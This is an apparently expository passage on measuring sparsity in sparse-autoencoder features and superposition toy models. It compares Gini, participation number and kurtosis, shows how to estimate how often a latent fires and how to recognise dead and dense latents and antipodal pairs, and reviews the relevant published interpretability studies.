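The Gini index was the only one of the fifteen formulas compared that met all six criteria, but measures outside that list also meet them. One minus the Treves-Rolls ratio does. It depends only on the ratio of the variance to the squared mean, which scaling and cloning leave unchanged and which transfers and rising tides reduce. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) reports a proof by Diao and colleagues that a family called the PQ Index also meets the criteria. One member of that family is one minus the square root of the Treves-Rolls ratio. *A Generalised Differential Framework for Measuring Signal Sparsity* (Maronidis, Chatzilari and colleagues, 2016) constructs another family that meets them, with an adjustable order and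 the Gini index as its first-order member. In its experiments on reconstructing compressed signals, the best order depended on the data.

These measures can rank the same codes differently. By the Gini index, (2, 2, 0, 0) is sparser than (2.8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4), with a score of 0.50 against 0.45, but the second code is sparser by participation number, which is 1.92 for it and 2 for the first. The Gini index is more sensitive to the weak features, and the participation number is more sensitive to the strong one. The six criteria cannot determine which measure is better.

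### Whether features resemble wealth

Several of the criteria are questionable for features. Hurley and Rickard call one of them, cloning, arguable for some applications. If one activation has 20 active features out of 1,000 and another has 40 out of 2,000, the two have the same share of active features, and the Gini index scores them as equally sparse. But if both activations have 512 dimensions, the second has twice as many features adding interference in the same space. A measure used for claims about interference should therefore change under cloning, and L0 and the participation number both double.

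Under the Babies criterion, adding zeros to a vector makes it sparser, so adding inactive latents to a dictionary raises the score. When $k$ of $N$ latents are active at equal strength, the Gini index is exactly $1 - k/N$. Dead latents raise the Gini index, just as they lower the ratio of mean L0 to dictionary size. Differences in Gini values between SAEs of different widths therefore mostly reflect width.

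The Robin Hood criterion, that moving strength from a stronger feature to a weaker one should make a code less sparse, is harder to judge. In the triangle of three feature directions, strengths of 3 and 1 on two features give readings of 2.5 and 0 after the ReLU, while strengths of 2 and 2 give 1 and 1. The first code is sparser according to every graded measure in the table, yet the simple readout loses its weaker feature. Concentration makes a code easier to summarise by its strongest feature but doesn't make the other features easier to read.

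Scaling means that a measure doesn't change when every coefficient is multiplied by the same positive constant. Maronidis and colleagues argue that a signal of five coefficients all equal to $10^{-10}$ is "totally non-sparse", since no coefficient is small compared with the others. That is surely right for an economist measuring inequality, because a village where everyone owns one penny is equal. For a feature table, it is more natural to say that no feature is active and the values are noise.

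An input with no active features has no score, because the formulas divide zero by zero. This case is common in toy models. With 400 independent features that each fire on 0.1% of inputs, 67% of inputs have no active feature, and an average Gini index would have to leave them out.

Unlike money, feature strengths also may not share a common unit. A strength of 2 on one latent can affect the model's output less than 0.2 on another, even when both decoder directions have length 1. For most claims about superposition, it seems safer to report L0 with a stated threshold and add the participation number as a check. If the two are close, the active strengths are fairly even and the threshold matters little. If L0 is 60 and the participation number is 8, many of the active latents are only weakly active, and a different threshold could easily change the result.

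*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) measures sparsity with L0 and uses entropy and the Gini coefficient to describe how evenly an SAE uses its features. A high Gini coefficient can be a bad sign here, because it may mean that a few latents account for most of the activation while the others go largely unused.

### Kurtosis and firing frequency

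All these formulas also work on columns, with averages taken over inputs instead of features. Kurtosis is popular for columns because the distribution of a rarely active feature's activations has a tall spike at zero and a long tail.

Suppose that a feature $X$ is zero with probability $1-p$ and otherwise has a strength spread uniformly between 0 and 1, as in the synthetic data of Elhage and colleagues. When the feature is active, the average of its square is 1/3 and the average of its fourth power is 1/5. Over all inputs, these averages become $p/3$ and $p/5$, so

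$$\text{kurtosis} = \frac{E[X^4]}{E[X^2]^2} = \frac{p/5}{(p/3)^2} = \frac{9}{5p} = \frac{1.8}{p}$$

If the feature instead has the same strength $s$ whenever it is active, the result is $p s^4 / (p s^2)^2 = 1/p$. In both cases, kurtosis rises as the feature becomes rarer, as a sparsity measure should. But you can't convert kurtosis to a firing frequency without knowing how the strengths vary. A kurtosis of 18 corresponds to a firing frequency of 10% if the strengths are uniformly distributed and 5.6% if they are constant.

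A feature can also score well without ever being off. The Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that decay exponentially on both sides, has $E[X^2] = 2b^2$ and $E[X^4] = 24b^4$, where $b$ sets its width, so its kurtosis is $24/4 = 6$. An always-active Laplace variable therefore gets the same score as the uniform case with $p = 0.3$, where the feature is silent on 70% of inputs. Taking the absolute value of the Laplace variable gives an exponential distribution, which is a more realistic model for strengths that cannot be negative. Its uncentred kurtosis is also 6.

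Other graded measures have the same weakness, but they match the exponential to different frequencies.

| Measure | Always-active exponential | Firing frequency at which the uniform case scores the same |
|---|---|---|
| Uncentred kurtosis | 6 | 30% |
| Treves-Rolls ratio | 0.5 | 67% |
| Gini | 0.5 | 75% |

Another problem is that most statistics software subtracts the mean before computing kurtosis. For a feature that fires with constant strength on a fraction $p$ of inputs, centred kurtosis is $(1 - 3p + 3p^2)/(p(1-p))$, which stays the same when $p$ and $1-p$ are swapped. A feature that fires on 99% of inputs therefore scores 98, the same as one that fires on 1%. Without centring, the two features score 1.01 and 100 respectively.

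Estimating kurtosis for rare features also takes a lot of data. The uncentred kurtosis of $n$ observations cannot exceed $n$, so a sample of 1,000 inputs cannot give a value near 10,000 for a feature that fires once in 10,000 inputs. If some activations are exactly zero, it is simpler to report the firing frequency and describe the distribution of the nonzero strengths separately.

### Deng, Tao and Benton's measurements

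In 2023, Deng and colleagues made one of the first attempts to measure the sparsity of features inside language models. They wanted a metric that did not depend on the overall scale of the activations, changed smoothly, and was close to $k$ for data made from $k$ fully active features. They compared four candidates, all computed after sparse coding had found a dictionary and a set of strengths.

- The number of nonzero strengths per activation, which is mean L0.
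- The final value of the sparse coding loss, meaning reconstruction error plus $\lambda$ times total strength.
- The average coefficient norm, which in its usual form is the average total strength divided by the average largest strength. On single codes like the four above, it would give 1, 1.33, 4 and 1.01.
- The normalised loss, which is the final loss divided by $\lambda$ times the average largest strength. With perfect reconstruction, it equals the average coefficient norm. Otherwise it also charges for whatever the dictionary failed to rebuild.

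A test of the metrics used synthetic activations with 256 dimensions and 1,024 random feature directions. Each activation had $a$ active features on average, with strengths spread uniformly between 0 and 1, plus some noise. Because an active feature had an average strength of one half, the correct score was taken to be $a/2$. The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss tracked the correct score well up to about 20 (about 40 active features), then levelled off. The count of nonzero strengths was too high.

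The results held when Deng and colleagues changed the noise or made the dictionary four times wider than the set of true features. They were worse in small spaces. With 64 dimensions, data with 20 active features was hard to distinguish from data that wasn't sparse. Deng and colleagues also warn that performance may worsen when features greatly outnumber dimensions, because sums of many random directions start to look Gaussian. This is a serious limitation for research on superposition, where people suspect there are a very large number of features.

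The average coefficient norm and the normalised loss distinguished sparse combinations of features from all three kinds of non-sparse data tested: Gaussian noise, noise vectors whose length varied widely, and vectors of random signs. The nonzero count failed on the noise of varying length, and the final loss failed on the Gaussian noise.

They then tested language models: four sizes of BERT, three TinyStories models, and models from the GPT-2 and GPT-Neo families. For most of these they examined only the token embeddings, the vectors a model looks up for each token before processing any context. Every model's normalised loss was much lower than that of a standard Gaussian, and within the range where the metric had worked on synthetic data. The score rose with embedding size, but less than proportionally, and BERT models were slightly sparser than TinyStories models. Some directions were easy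 to interpret. For example, the three strongest for the token "season" corresponded to broadcast shows, seasons of the year and lengths of time.

They examined later layers only in BERT, using sentences from Wikipedia abstracts. The embedding layer was generally the sparsest. Sparsity fell in the layers after it and rose again towards the end. They suggest that the middle layers detect many high-level features and the final layers keep only those needed for the prediction, but didn't test this explanation.

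The numbers should be treated with caution. The sparse coding algorithm adds a direction only if its dot product with what remains of the activation is greater than $\lambda/2$. Deng and colleagues recommend setting $\lambda$ to about 10% of the largest strength, so the activity threshold is about 5% of that strength. In the layer experiment, they were unable to adapt $\lambda$ and used one value for all layers of a model. If activations were larger in some layers than in others, the threshold relative to activation size also differed, which could explain part of the pattern.

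The standard Gaussian is also a fairly weak control, because it spreads its variance equally over all dimensions, while real embeddings may have most of theirs in a few. A Gaussian confined to 20 of 256 dimensions contains no sparse features, yet 20 perpendicular directions are enough to reconstruct its samples exactly if their strengths may be negative. Tight clusters of embeddings would also lower the score, since a single direction per cluster can account for most of each embedding in it. The comparison does show that the embeddings have *some* structure that a short sum of directions can capture.

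### Random networks as a control

Researchers need an untrained network of the same design to tell whether the structure comes from training, since even a well-matched Gaussian can't show this. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on several versions with random weights. One version was the model at initialisation. In two others, they replaced the trained weights with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance, but one of these kept the trained embeddings. A further control kept the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh random noise, so a repeated token had a different embedding each time.

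They scored the SAEs on reconstruction and automated interpretability. In the interpretability test, one language model explains what makes a latent fire, and a model then uses the explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in new examples activate the latent. In the largest Pythia model, the interpretability scores for trained and randomised networks overlapped, while the noise-input control scored close to chance. Reconstruction scores were also often similar. The trained network had a clearer advantage in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that such scores could be used to distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one.

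L0 couldn't have distinguished the networks, because most of these SAEs were designed to keep exactly 32 latents active on every token. Chaudhry and colleagues note that SAE researchers typically choose the number of active components, whereas in compressed sensing it is an unknown property of the data. The informative measure is how well an SAE reconstructs the activations at a given sparsity, and random networks did surprisingly well on it.

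Heap and colleagues consider two explanations for why random weights produce activations that suit a sparse dictionary, but don't choose between them. The first is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and random layers preserve this. Multiplying a sum of feature directions by a matrix gives a sum of new directions with the same strengths, so a linear layer can't destroy the sparse structure in that sense. The second is that random layers create apparent sparsity themselves. When Heap and colleagues passed synthetic data through a small random network, the outputs for purely Gaussian inputs were almost as easy to encode sparsely as the outputs for inputs built from sparse features. A fair control for the later layers in Deng and colleagues' BERT experiment would therefore be Gaussian data passed through the same number of random layers.

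The trained networks did differ from the random ones in what their latents responded to. Heap and colleagues computed the entropy of each latent's activation across tokens, which is low if the latent fires on one token and high if it fires on many. The entropy rose with depth in trained models, but in random models it tended to be lower and didn't rise in the same way, so their latents mostly fired on one or a few specific tokens. Such latents are easy to explain, which may be why the interpretability scores were high. Heap and colleagues say they don't claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

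*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found a much sharper contrast when it looked for readable features directly in a model's raw dimensions, without SAEs. With random weights, two of three models yielded no features in 200 attempts, and the third yielded one, which responded to an incoherent set of tokens. The two results are compatible because an SAE trained on a random network can learn directions that single out individual words, whereas a method that reads the raw dimensions is limited to those directions.

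Other controls keep the trained language model and randomise the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes parts of the SAE at random values. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) replaces a trained encoder with 131,072 random directions and a single activity threshold, set so that the mean number of active latents (122.6) roughly matches the real SAE's (127.8). The distributions were still quite different. The random code had a median of only 50 active latents, so a minority of tokens with very many active latents must have raised the mean, and 11% of its latents never fired on the sample used to set the threshold. The learned features did better on the paper's matching tasks, even though the two codes had similar mean L0.

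## Measuring how often a learned feature fires

The firing frequency of an SAE's latent is easy to compute, but the result depends on which text the researcher runs through the model, how much text they use, and whether an "input" means a token or a whole document. These choices matter most for latents that fire very rarely or very often. A rare latent can look dead in a small sample, and one that fires on a third of all tokens hardly seems sparse.

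### Counting firings

To measure firing frequencies, a researcher runs a sample of text through the model and the SAE, counts the inputs on which each latent's activation exceeds a threshold, and divides by the number of inputs. Bricken and colleagues treat each token as an input, use a threshold of zero, and call the result feature density.

A latent's token frequency doesn't show how its firings are spread across documents. Suppose every document has 200 tokens. One latent fires on a single token in every document, and another fires on half the tokens in 1% of documents. Both have a token frequency of 0.5%, but their document frequencies are 100% and 1%.

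Clavié, Lee and colleagues (2026) used latents as search terms in *Latent Terms*, so they needed counts over a document collection. They trained SAEs with 32,768 latents, 16 of them active per token, on models that turn text into vectors for search. They ranked documents with BM25, a standard keyword formula that gives more weight to terms found in few documents. The latents' frequencies roughly followed Zipf's law, under which the $r$-th most common word appears about $1/r$ times as often as the most common one. (Some synthetic tests of SAEs use similarly heavy-tailed frequencies.) The clearest departure from Zipf's law was a group of extremely common latents. Pooling tokens into documents may explain part of this, since a latent with an independent 3% chance of firing on each token appears in about 95% of 100-token documents.

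The threshold matters because weak activations are often less specific. Bricken and colleagues examined a latent that responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the model's training tokens. Arabic script accounted for 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, but the share was 25% where the latent was barely active and 98% where its activation exceeded 5. The latent also failed to fire on some Arabic tokens, including several instances of the prefix "al-", on which another latent fired. Raising the threshold would remove most of the activations on non-Arabic tokens but also exclude more of the Arabic ones, so no threshold makes the latent's frequency exactly that of Arabic script.

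Frequencies within one SAE can range from one in ten million to one in two. On a linear axis, nearly every latent would fall in the first bar of a histogram, so researchers plot the logarithm of the frequency. Latents that never fired need a separate count, because zero has no logarithm. A peak at the left edge of the plot may just be latents that fired once, because the lowest possible nonzero frequencies in a sample of $N$ tokens are $1/N$, $2/N$ and $3/N$, which are far apart on a log scale.

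### Two clusters of latents

Many of Bricken and colleagues' histograms have two peaks. In one SAE, the peaks are near $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-5}$, and the right-hand one may be two peaks, near $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-3}$. They call the left group the ultralow density cluster and the right group the high density cluster, although a latent at $10^{-5}$ fires only once in 100,000 tokens. They report informally that almost all latents in the high density cluster were interpretable and almost none in the ultralow density cluster were.

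In the SAE that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely, 168 of the 4,096 latents never fired on 100 million examples, and another 292 fired on fewer than one in a million. In larger dictionaries with a strong L1 penalty, the two clusters often overlapped, but they could still be separated by also looking at each latent's encoder bias and the dot product of its encoder and decoder directions.

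In *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic's Dictionary Learning Paper*, Neel Nanda replicated the work Bricken and colleagues did at Anthropic, using another one-layer model. None of his 16,384 latents was completely dead, but about 60% belonged to a separate cluster with frequencies below $10^{-4}$. Without that cluster, the SAE still preserved 91% of the layer's contribution to prediction, down from 92%.

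Bricken and colleagues report that 11% of their latents are dead or ultralow, but they put the cut-off at $10^{-6}$. The latents in their histogram's peak near $10^{-5}$ are mostly interpretable, yet they would fall below Nanda's cut-off. Looking for the gap in each SAE's own histogram is therefore safer than copying a cut-off from another paper.

Nanda found that his rare latents were nearly all detecting the same thing. The encoder directions of 97.5% of them had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with their average, and 95% of them fired on one input. Their decoder directions, however, varied widely. A second SAE with a different random seed learned almost the same encoder direction, which Nanda took as a sign that the direction reflected something real about the model.

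A commenter on Nanda's post suggested instead that these latents were still dying. The L1 penalty pushes a useless latent to fire as rarely as possible. The data determine which direction achieves this, so useless latents would converge on the same direction whatever the seed. Since a latent's encoder weights change only when it fires, its decline would slow as it fired less often. Nanda found this persuasive, and it fits Bricken and colleagues' observation that longer training kills more of the latents in the ultralow cluster.

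But the commenter also predicted that such latents would fire less and less often, whereas Nanda's fired more often late in training. He had been regularly re-initialising every latent with a firing frequency below $10^{-5}$. After about 1.6 billion tokens, the cluster drifted above that threshold, and the resets stopped affecting it. When he trained another SAE whose weights had to be perpendicular to the shared direction, a new cluster formed around a different direction. Whatever the exact mechanism, this makes it likely that training creates the cluster and the data only determine its direction.

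### How many tokens a measurement needs

If a latent fires independently on a share $p$ of tokens, the probability that it never fires in $N$ tokens is

$$(1-p)^N \approx e^{-pN}$$

For a latent with a frequency of one in a million, this is $e^{-1}$, or 37%, in a million tokens.

| True frequency | No firings in 1 million tokens | In 10 million | In 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-5}$ | 0.005% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
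| $10^{-6}$ | 37% | 0.005% | almost 0 |
| $10^{-7}$ | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| $10^{-8}$ | 99% | 90% | 37% |

When a latent hasn't fired in $N$ tokens, the 95% upper bound on its frequency $p$ is about $3/N$, because setting $e^{-pN}$ to 0.05 gives $p = 3.0/N$. For the 168 dead latents that Bricken and colleagues reported, the bound is about three firings per 100 million tokens.

The label "dead" therefore depends on the size of the sample. If Bricken and colleagues had used only a million tokens, each of their 292 ultralow latents would have had at least a 37% chance of not firing, so the expected number of "dead" latents would have been at least 275 instead of 168 for the same SAE. A statement such as "no firings in 100 million tokens of web text" avoids the problem.

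Measuring a low firing frequency accurately takes even more data than detecting it. With $n$ observed firings, the relative standard error is about $1/\sqrt{n}$, so 100 firings give an error of about 10%. A latent that fires on one in a million tokens needs around 100 million tokens to fire 100 times.

All of this assumes that firings are independent, but they usually cluster because a document tends to stay on one subject. The earlier example was a latent that fires on half the tokens of 1% of documents. In a sample of 1,000 documents with 1,000 tokens each, it will fire in about ten documents, give or take three, so its estimated frequency is 0.5% with a standard error of 0.16 percentage points. The formula for independent tokens gives a standard error of 0.007 percentage points, about 22 times too small.

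Clustering can also make a latent look dead when it isn't. A latent that fires on half the tokens of one document in 100,000 has a token frequency of five in a million. It would have less than a 1% chance of never firing in a million independently drawn tokens, but in the sample of 1,000 whole documents that chance is 99%. For such a latent, the relevant $N$ is the number of documents, so drawing a few tokens from each of many documents works much better than reading a few documents in full.

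### The same latent on different text

A latent that fires on half the tokens in 1% of documents fires on 0.5% of tokens overall. In a specialist collection where it fires on half the tokens in half the documents, that figure is 25%. The same latent, with the same model and SAE, is therefore fairly uncommon in the first dataset and dense in the second.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) provides evidence that such shifts happen in practice. Dorrell's theory implies that a dictionary optimised for a dataset won't contain a latent that fires only when another does. For example, if "labrador" fires only together with "dog", the SAE can lower its loss by replacing "dog" with "other dogs". He tested this condition on an SAE for GPT-2 small trained on OpenWebText, a collection of English web pages. Among about 3,700 sufficiently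 active latents, no pair violated the condition on that text, and he found no violations on English Wikipedia either.

A latent's firing frequency, its co-occurrence with other latents and its apparent meaning can all change when the text changes. Latents fired differently on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code than on the original web text. On French Wikipedia, a latent for French loan words fired widely, including every time a latent for words like "as" fired. Another latent responded to stray spaces in prose but to indentation throughout code. In code, it fired whenever a latent for more deeply nested indentation did. On the original web text, the nested-indentation latent had responded to islands and beaches.

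The training data also affect which latents an SAE learns. Bricken and colleagues expect rare features to be harder to learn because the SAE sees fewer examples of them. If they are right, an SAE trained only on legal text could learn legal features that one trained on general web text would miss, because those features would be much more frequent in the legal text.

Frequency can also change over the course of a text. Bricken and colleagues noticed that a latent for DNA sequences may be inactive on the first few tokens of a sequence, but by the end of a long one it is the only active latent. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found latents that track the distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole input.

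A latent's measured frequency can depend on the length of the passages. Suppose a latent fires only on the first 50 tokens of every input. Its frequency is 39% with 128-token passages, the length Nanda used for training, and 4.9% with 1,024-token passages, the length Sun and colleagues used to search for position latents. A latent that fires at random throughout the text could have the same average frequency, so it helps to plot frequency against position as well.

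### Cut-offs for dead, rare and common latents

Researchers draw the lines between frequency classes in quite different places.

| Label | Cut-off | Used by |
|---|---|---|
| Dead | no firings in 100 million examples | Bricken and colleagues |
| Ultralow density | below 0.0001% | Bricken and colleagues |
| Ultra-low frequency | below 0.01% | Nanda |
| Almost dead | below 0.001% | Balagansky and colleagues |
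| Too infrequent to test | below 0.001% | Graham and colleagues |
| Extremely common | above 2% | Graham and colleagues |
| Dense | above 10% | Sun and colleagues |

Balagansky, Aksenov and colleagues (2025), in *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets*, showed that the number of almost dead latents depends on how the SAE is run as well as how it was trained. They trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma 2 2B and allowed 128 active latents per token. Since mean L0 is the sum of the firing frequencies, the average frequency was 128/65,536, or 0.20%. When they allowed only 32 active latents at test time, the average fell to 0.05%, and many more latents dropped below 0.001%. More latents stayed alive in an SAE trained to reconstruct well at every level up to 128.

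In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) chose latents for a test of methods that write fluent text to activate a given latent. They adjusted some of their frequency cut-offs to the size of the dictionary. For SAEs with about 16,000 latents, they called a frequency below 0.1% low and one above 0.5% high. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, they used 0.012% and 0.061%, roughly eight times lower. This makes sense if both dictionaries have a similar mean L0, because the average latent in the larger one then fires about an eighth as often. But it also means that a frequency of 0.07% counts as low in the smaller SAE and high in the larger one.

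A fixed cut-off is useful for checking whether there are enough examples to interpret a latent, which depends on the latent's absolute frequency and the sample size. A relative cut-off is better for judging whether a latent fires unusually often or rarely for its SAE, because it compares the latent's frequency with the average, which is the mean L0 divided by the number of latents.

### Dense latents in Gemma 2

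Sun and colleagues studied latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. These latents are hard to interpret from their top examples, and it was unclear whether they were real features or by-products of training. The researchers did most of their analysis on the 16,384-latent SAEs that Gemma Scope provides for each layer of Gemma 2 2B.

To see where dense latents come from, Sun and colleagues trained an SAE on layer 25 and found the subspace that its dense latents span. They then removed that subspace from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder. If training tended to produce dense latents regardless of the data, they should have reappeared, but very few did. As a control, they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, and the new SAE still had many dense ones. The results were the same with dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents.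 The number of dense latents also stabilized early in training.

Nanda's test of the ultra-low cluster followed similar logic but had the opposite result. His rare latents reappeared in a new direction after he ruled out the old one, so they seem to come from training. The dense latents of Sun and colleagues disappeared when part of the activations was removed, so they seem to depend on something in the model. But this doesn't show that each dense latent is a single feature, since the removed subspace may also contain mixtures of several.

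Sun and colleagues sorted the latents they could explain into six types.

| Type | What the latents track | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or input | sentence and paragraph mostly before layer 10, input throughout |
| Context-binding | the topic that is current in this particular text | middle layers |
| Nullspace | directions with little direct effect on the next token | last layers |
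| Alphabet | the first letter of the next token | final layer |
| Meaningful-word | nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to function words | early layers |
| Principal component | the direction in which activations vary most | most layers |

The context-binding latents are the oddest, because they respond to different things in different texts. One pair switched between facts about casinos and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one latent or the other while it continued a text, and a second language model judged which latent's examples the continuation resembled.

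For several pairs in the middle layers, the push reliably moved the continuation towards the topic that the latent had followed in that text. The judge rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53% to 80% when given examples from other texts. This suggests that the latents act as slots for the current topic, although Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the latents represent some abstract property nobody has recognised.

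Some nullspace latents appear to control how confident the model is. Just before the model predicts a token, it rescales the activation to a standard length. A large component in a direction that hardly affects the prediction still adds to the length, so the rescaling shrinks everything else and makes the prediction less certain. When Sun and colleagues removed one pair of these latents, the predictions became more certain. The effect was much smaller when they kept the rescaling factor fixed, which is consistent with this explanation.

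In layer 25, 21 alphabet latents are dense, and they make up 20% of the layer's dense latents. The layer therefore has about 105 dense latents, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each fires on at least 10% of tokens, so together they add at least 10.5 to L0, the average number of active latents per token.

### Antipodal pairs

Dense latents tend to come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. To measure this, Sun and colleagues gave each latent $i$ an antipodality score,

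$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i} \; \cos(e_i, e_j)\,\cos(d_i, d_j)$$

where $e$ and $d$ are encoder and decoder directions. The score is close to 1 if some other latent has both directions reversed, since the product of two cosines near −1 is near 1. Two near-copies would also score close to 1, but Sun and colleagues checked and found none. Most latents with frequencies above 30% scored above 0.9. The pattern also appeared in GPT-2 and in TopK SAEs.

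A latent's strength can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that varies both above and below its usual value. Dorrell worked out when this happens for data that vary along only one direction. Let $x$ be the position along that direction and $b$ the decoder's constant offset. One latent can represent values above $b$, and another, pointing the opposite way, can represent values below it. Whichever latent is active needs a strength of $|x - b|$. When the L1 penalty is small, the SAE reconstructs the data almost perfectly, and the best $b$ is the median of $x$, because the median minimises the average of $|x - b|$.

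If $x$ is at its lowest value on more than half of inputs, that value is the median and nothing lies below it, so one latent is enough. If a feature is active on more than half of inputs with varying strength, values lie on both sides of the median, and the SAE needs two latents. Dorrell proved that two latents are always enough in this setting, even if the data contain a distant cluster that might seem to need its own latent.

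For example, if a feature is absent on 20% of inputs and its strength is otherwise spread uniformly between 0 and 1, its median strength over all inputs is 0.375.

| | One latent, $b = 0$ | Antipodal pair, $b = 0.375$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average total strength | 0.40 | 0.29 |
| Firing frequencies | 80% | 50% and 50% |
| Mean L0 | 0.8 | 1 |

The pair of latents has a lower L1 penalty, but neither latent fires on 80% of inputs, as the feature does. One fires when the feature is absent or weak. If the feature instead had a strength of exactly 1 on 80% of inputs, the median would be 1, and the SAE would need only one latent, which would fire on the 20% of inputs where the feature is absent. An SAE can therefore represent a common feature with a latent that fires fairly rarely.

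The theory doesn't fully explain the pairs in Gemma 2. In the example, the pair lowers total strength but raises L0, so limiting the number of active latents, as Sun and colleagues' SAEs did, could favor the single latent. But many quantities in a real model may never be exactly zero. A single latent would then have to fire on every input and would lose its L0 advantage.

Dorrell also sees support for his 50% threshold in the claim that dense latents never fire on more than half of inputs. But Sun and colleagues mention earlier studies with latents that fired more often than that.

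### Whether a real feature must be rare

Elhage and colleagues assumed that features are rare because many properties of the world seldom occur. This is reasonable for most features, but rarity doesn't work as a test of whether something is a feature. A model can use a token's position in the sentence on every token, for example to judge when a full stop is due, and Sun and colleagues found directions that track this position. The ultralow clusters fire very rarely but are uninterpretable, so rarity isn't evidence of a real feature either.

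The case for dense features is stronger for some latents than for others. Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents they found, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of many sparse features. Even where the underlying quantities are dense, the latents may not match them. If two quantities are present on nearly every token, an SAE can often reconstruct them just as well from two blends of them, and the sparsity penalty does little to favor the originals.

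Some researchers have added a penalty on high-frequency latents to the training loss. Sun and colleagues argue against this because it would hide a part of the model that really is dense. Constraining every latent to the same low target frequency would have a similar effect. It seems better to leave dense latents in and report how much of mean L0 comes from them. For example, if dense latents contribute 15 of an SAE's mean L0 of 50, the SAE uses an average of 35 sparse latents per token.

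## Working out which kind of sparsity a superposition argument needs

The best-known evidence that sparse features lead to superposition is the toy model of Elhage and colleagues. Its features fire independently and are all equally rare, so the three kinds of sparsity (per feature, per input and per pair) rise and fall together, and the basic experiment can't show which of them makes superposition worthwhile. Either experiments with correlated features or a short calculation with two features can identify it.

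### The toy model

The model squeezes a list of $n$ feature strengths into $m$ numbers and then tries to rebuild the list. The strengths $x_i$ come from the synthetic data described earlier, where each is zero with probability $S$. A matrix $W$ does the squeezing, and its transpose does the rebuilding:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^T h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ in the smaller space. The readout works as in the triangle example, except that the model adds a constant $b_i$ before applying the ReLU. Elhage and colleagues call this the ReLU output model and compare it with a linear version that leaves out the ReLU. Training minimises

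$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

where the importance $I_i$ stands for how much a real network's task would depend on that feature.

Two numbers describe what a trained model does with a feature. The length of $W_i$ is close to 1 if the model represents the feature and close to 0 if it ignores the feature. The sum of $(\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2$ over all other features $j$ measures how much the feature shares its direction with them, where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ scaled to length 1. This sum is 0 if the feature is perpendicular to all others. If it is 1 or more, some group of other features can produce as large a value along that direction as the feature itself.

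The main experiment has 20 features in 5 dimensions with importance $I_i = 0.7^i$, so each feature is 30% less important than the one before. The linear model represents the five most important features in perpendicular directions and ignores the rest, whatever the value of $S$. The ReLU model does the same when $S = 0$, and sets the bias for each ignored feature to that feature's average value, which is the best constant guess.

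As $S$ rises, the ReLU model represents more than five features. It first arranges the less important ones in antipodal pairs, while the most important features keep their own dimensions the longest. At very high $S$, every feature it represents shares dimensions with others, some overlaps are positive, and the biases turn negative. The results for models with 80 features in 20 dimensions looked like a scaled-up version of this.

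### Why inputs with one active feature dominate

To see why the ReLU makes such a difference, Elhage and colleagues group the expected loss by how many features are active:

$$L = S^n L_0 + (1-S)S^{n-1} L_1 + (1-S)^2 S^{n-2} L_2 + \dots + (1-S)^n L_n$$

Here $L_k$ adds up the losses for every possible set of $k$ active features. For 20 features, the inputs divide as follows.

| $S$ | Mean L0 | None active | One active | Two or more active |
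|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2 | 12.2% | 27.0% | 60.8% |
| 0.99 | 0.2 | 81.8% | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.02 | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.02% |

Inputs with nothing active only penalise positive biases, so $L_1$ is the interesting term. When the active feature has strength 1, it becomes

$$\sum_i I_i\big(1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(\lVert W_i\rVert^2 + b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\, \mathrm{ReLU}(W_j \cdot W_i + b_j)^2$$

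The sum over single features falls when the model represents more of them. The sum over pairs is interference, and the ReLU makes a pair's term zero whenever $W_j \cdot W_i + b_j$ is negative. Opposite directions therefore add nothing to this sum on these inputs, which explains the antipodal pairs. A bias of −0.1 also removes the interference from an overlap of +0.1. It slightly reduces the output for the feature that is present, but the model can compensate by lengthening $W_i$.

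How close to 1 $S$ must be depends on the number of features, as the earlier example with 400 features showed. The ratio of inputs with two active features to inputs with one is $(n-1)(1-S)/(2S)$. When features are rarely active, this is about half of mean L0, so $L_1$ dominates only when mean L0 is far below 1. An argument from $L_1$ alone therefore doesn't apply to a language model with dozens of active features per token.

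Even in the toy model, $L_1$ explains which arrangement the model learns better than it explains the resulting loss. An antipodal pair with zero biases makes no error when only one of its features is active, and all of its loss comes from inputs where both are active.

### Two features in one dimension

With that, we can calculate the loss from superposition in the smallest case, two features in one dimension. Suppose each feature has importance 1 and is active on a share $p$ of inputs, and both are active together on a share $q$. Their strengths when active are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Without biases, the natural arrangements have these expected losses.

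| Arrangement | $W$ | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore one feature | (1, 0) | $p/3$ |
| Merge the two | (1/√2, 1/√2) | $p/3 - q/4$ |
| Antipodal pair | (1, −1) | $q/3$ |

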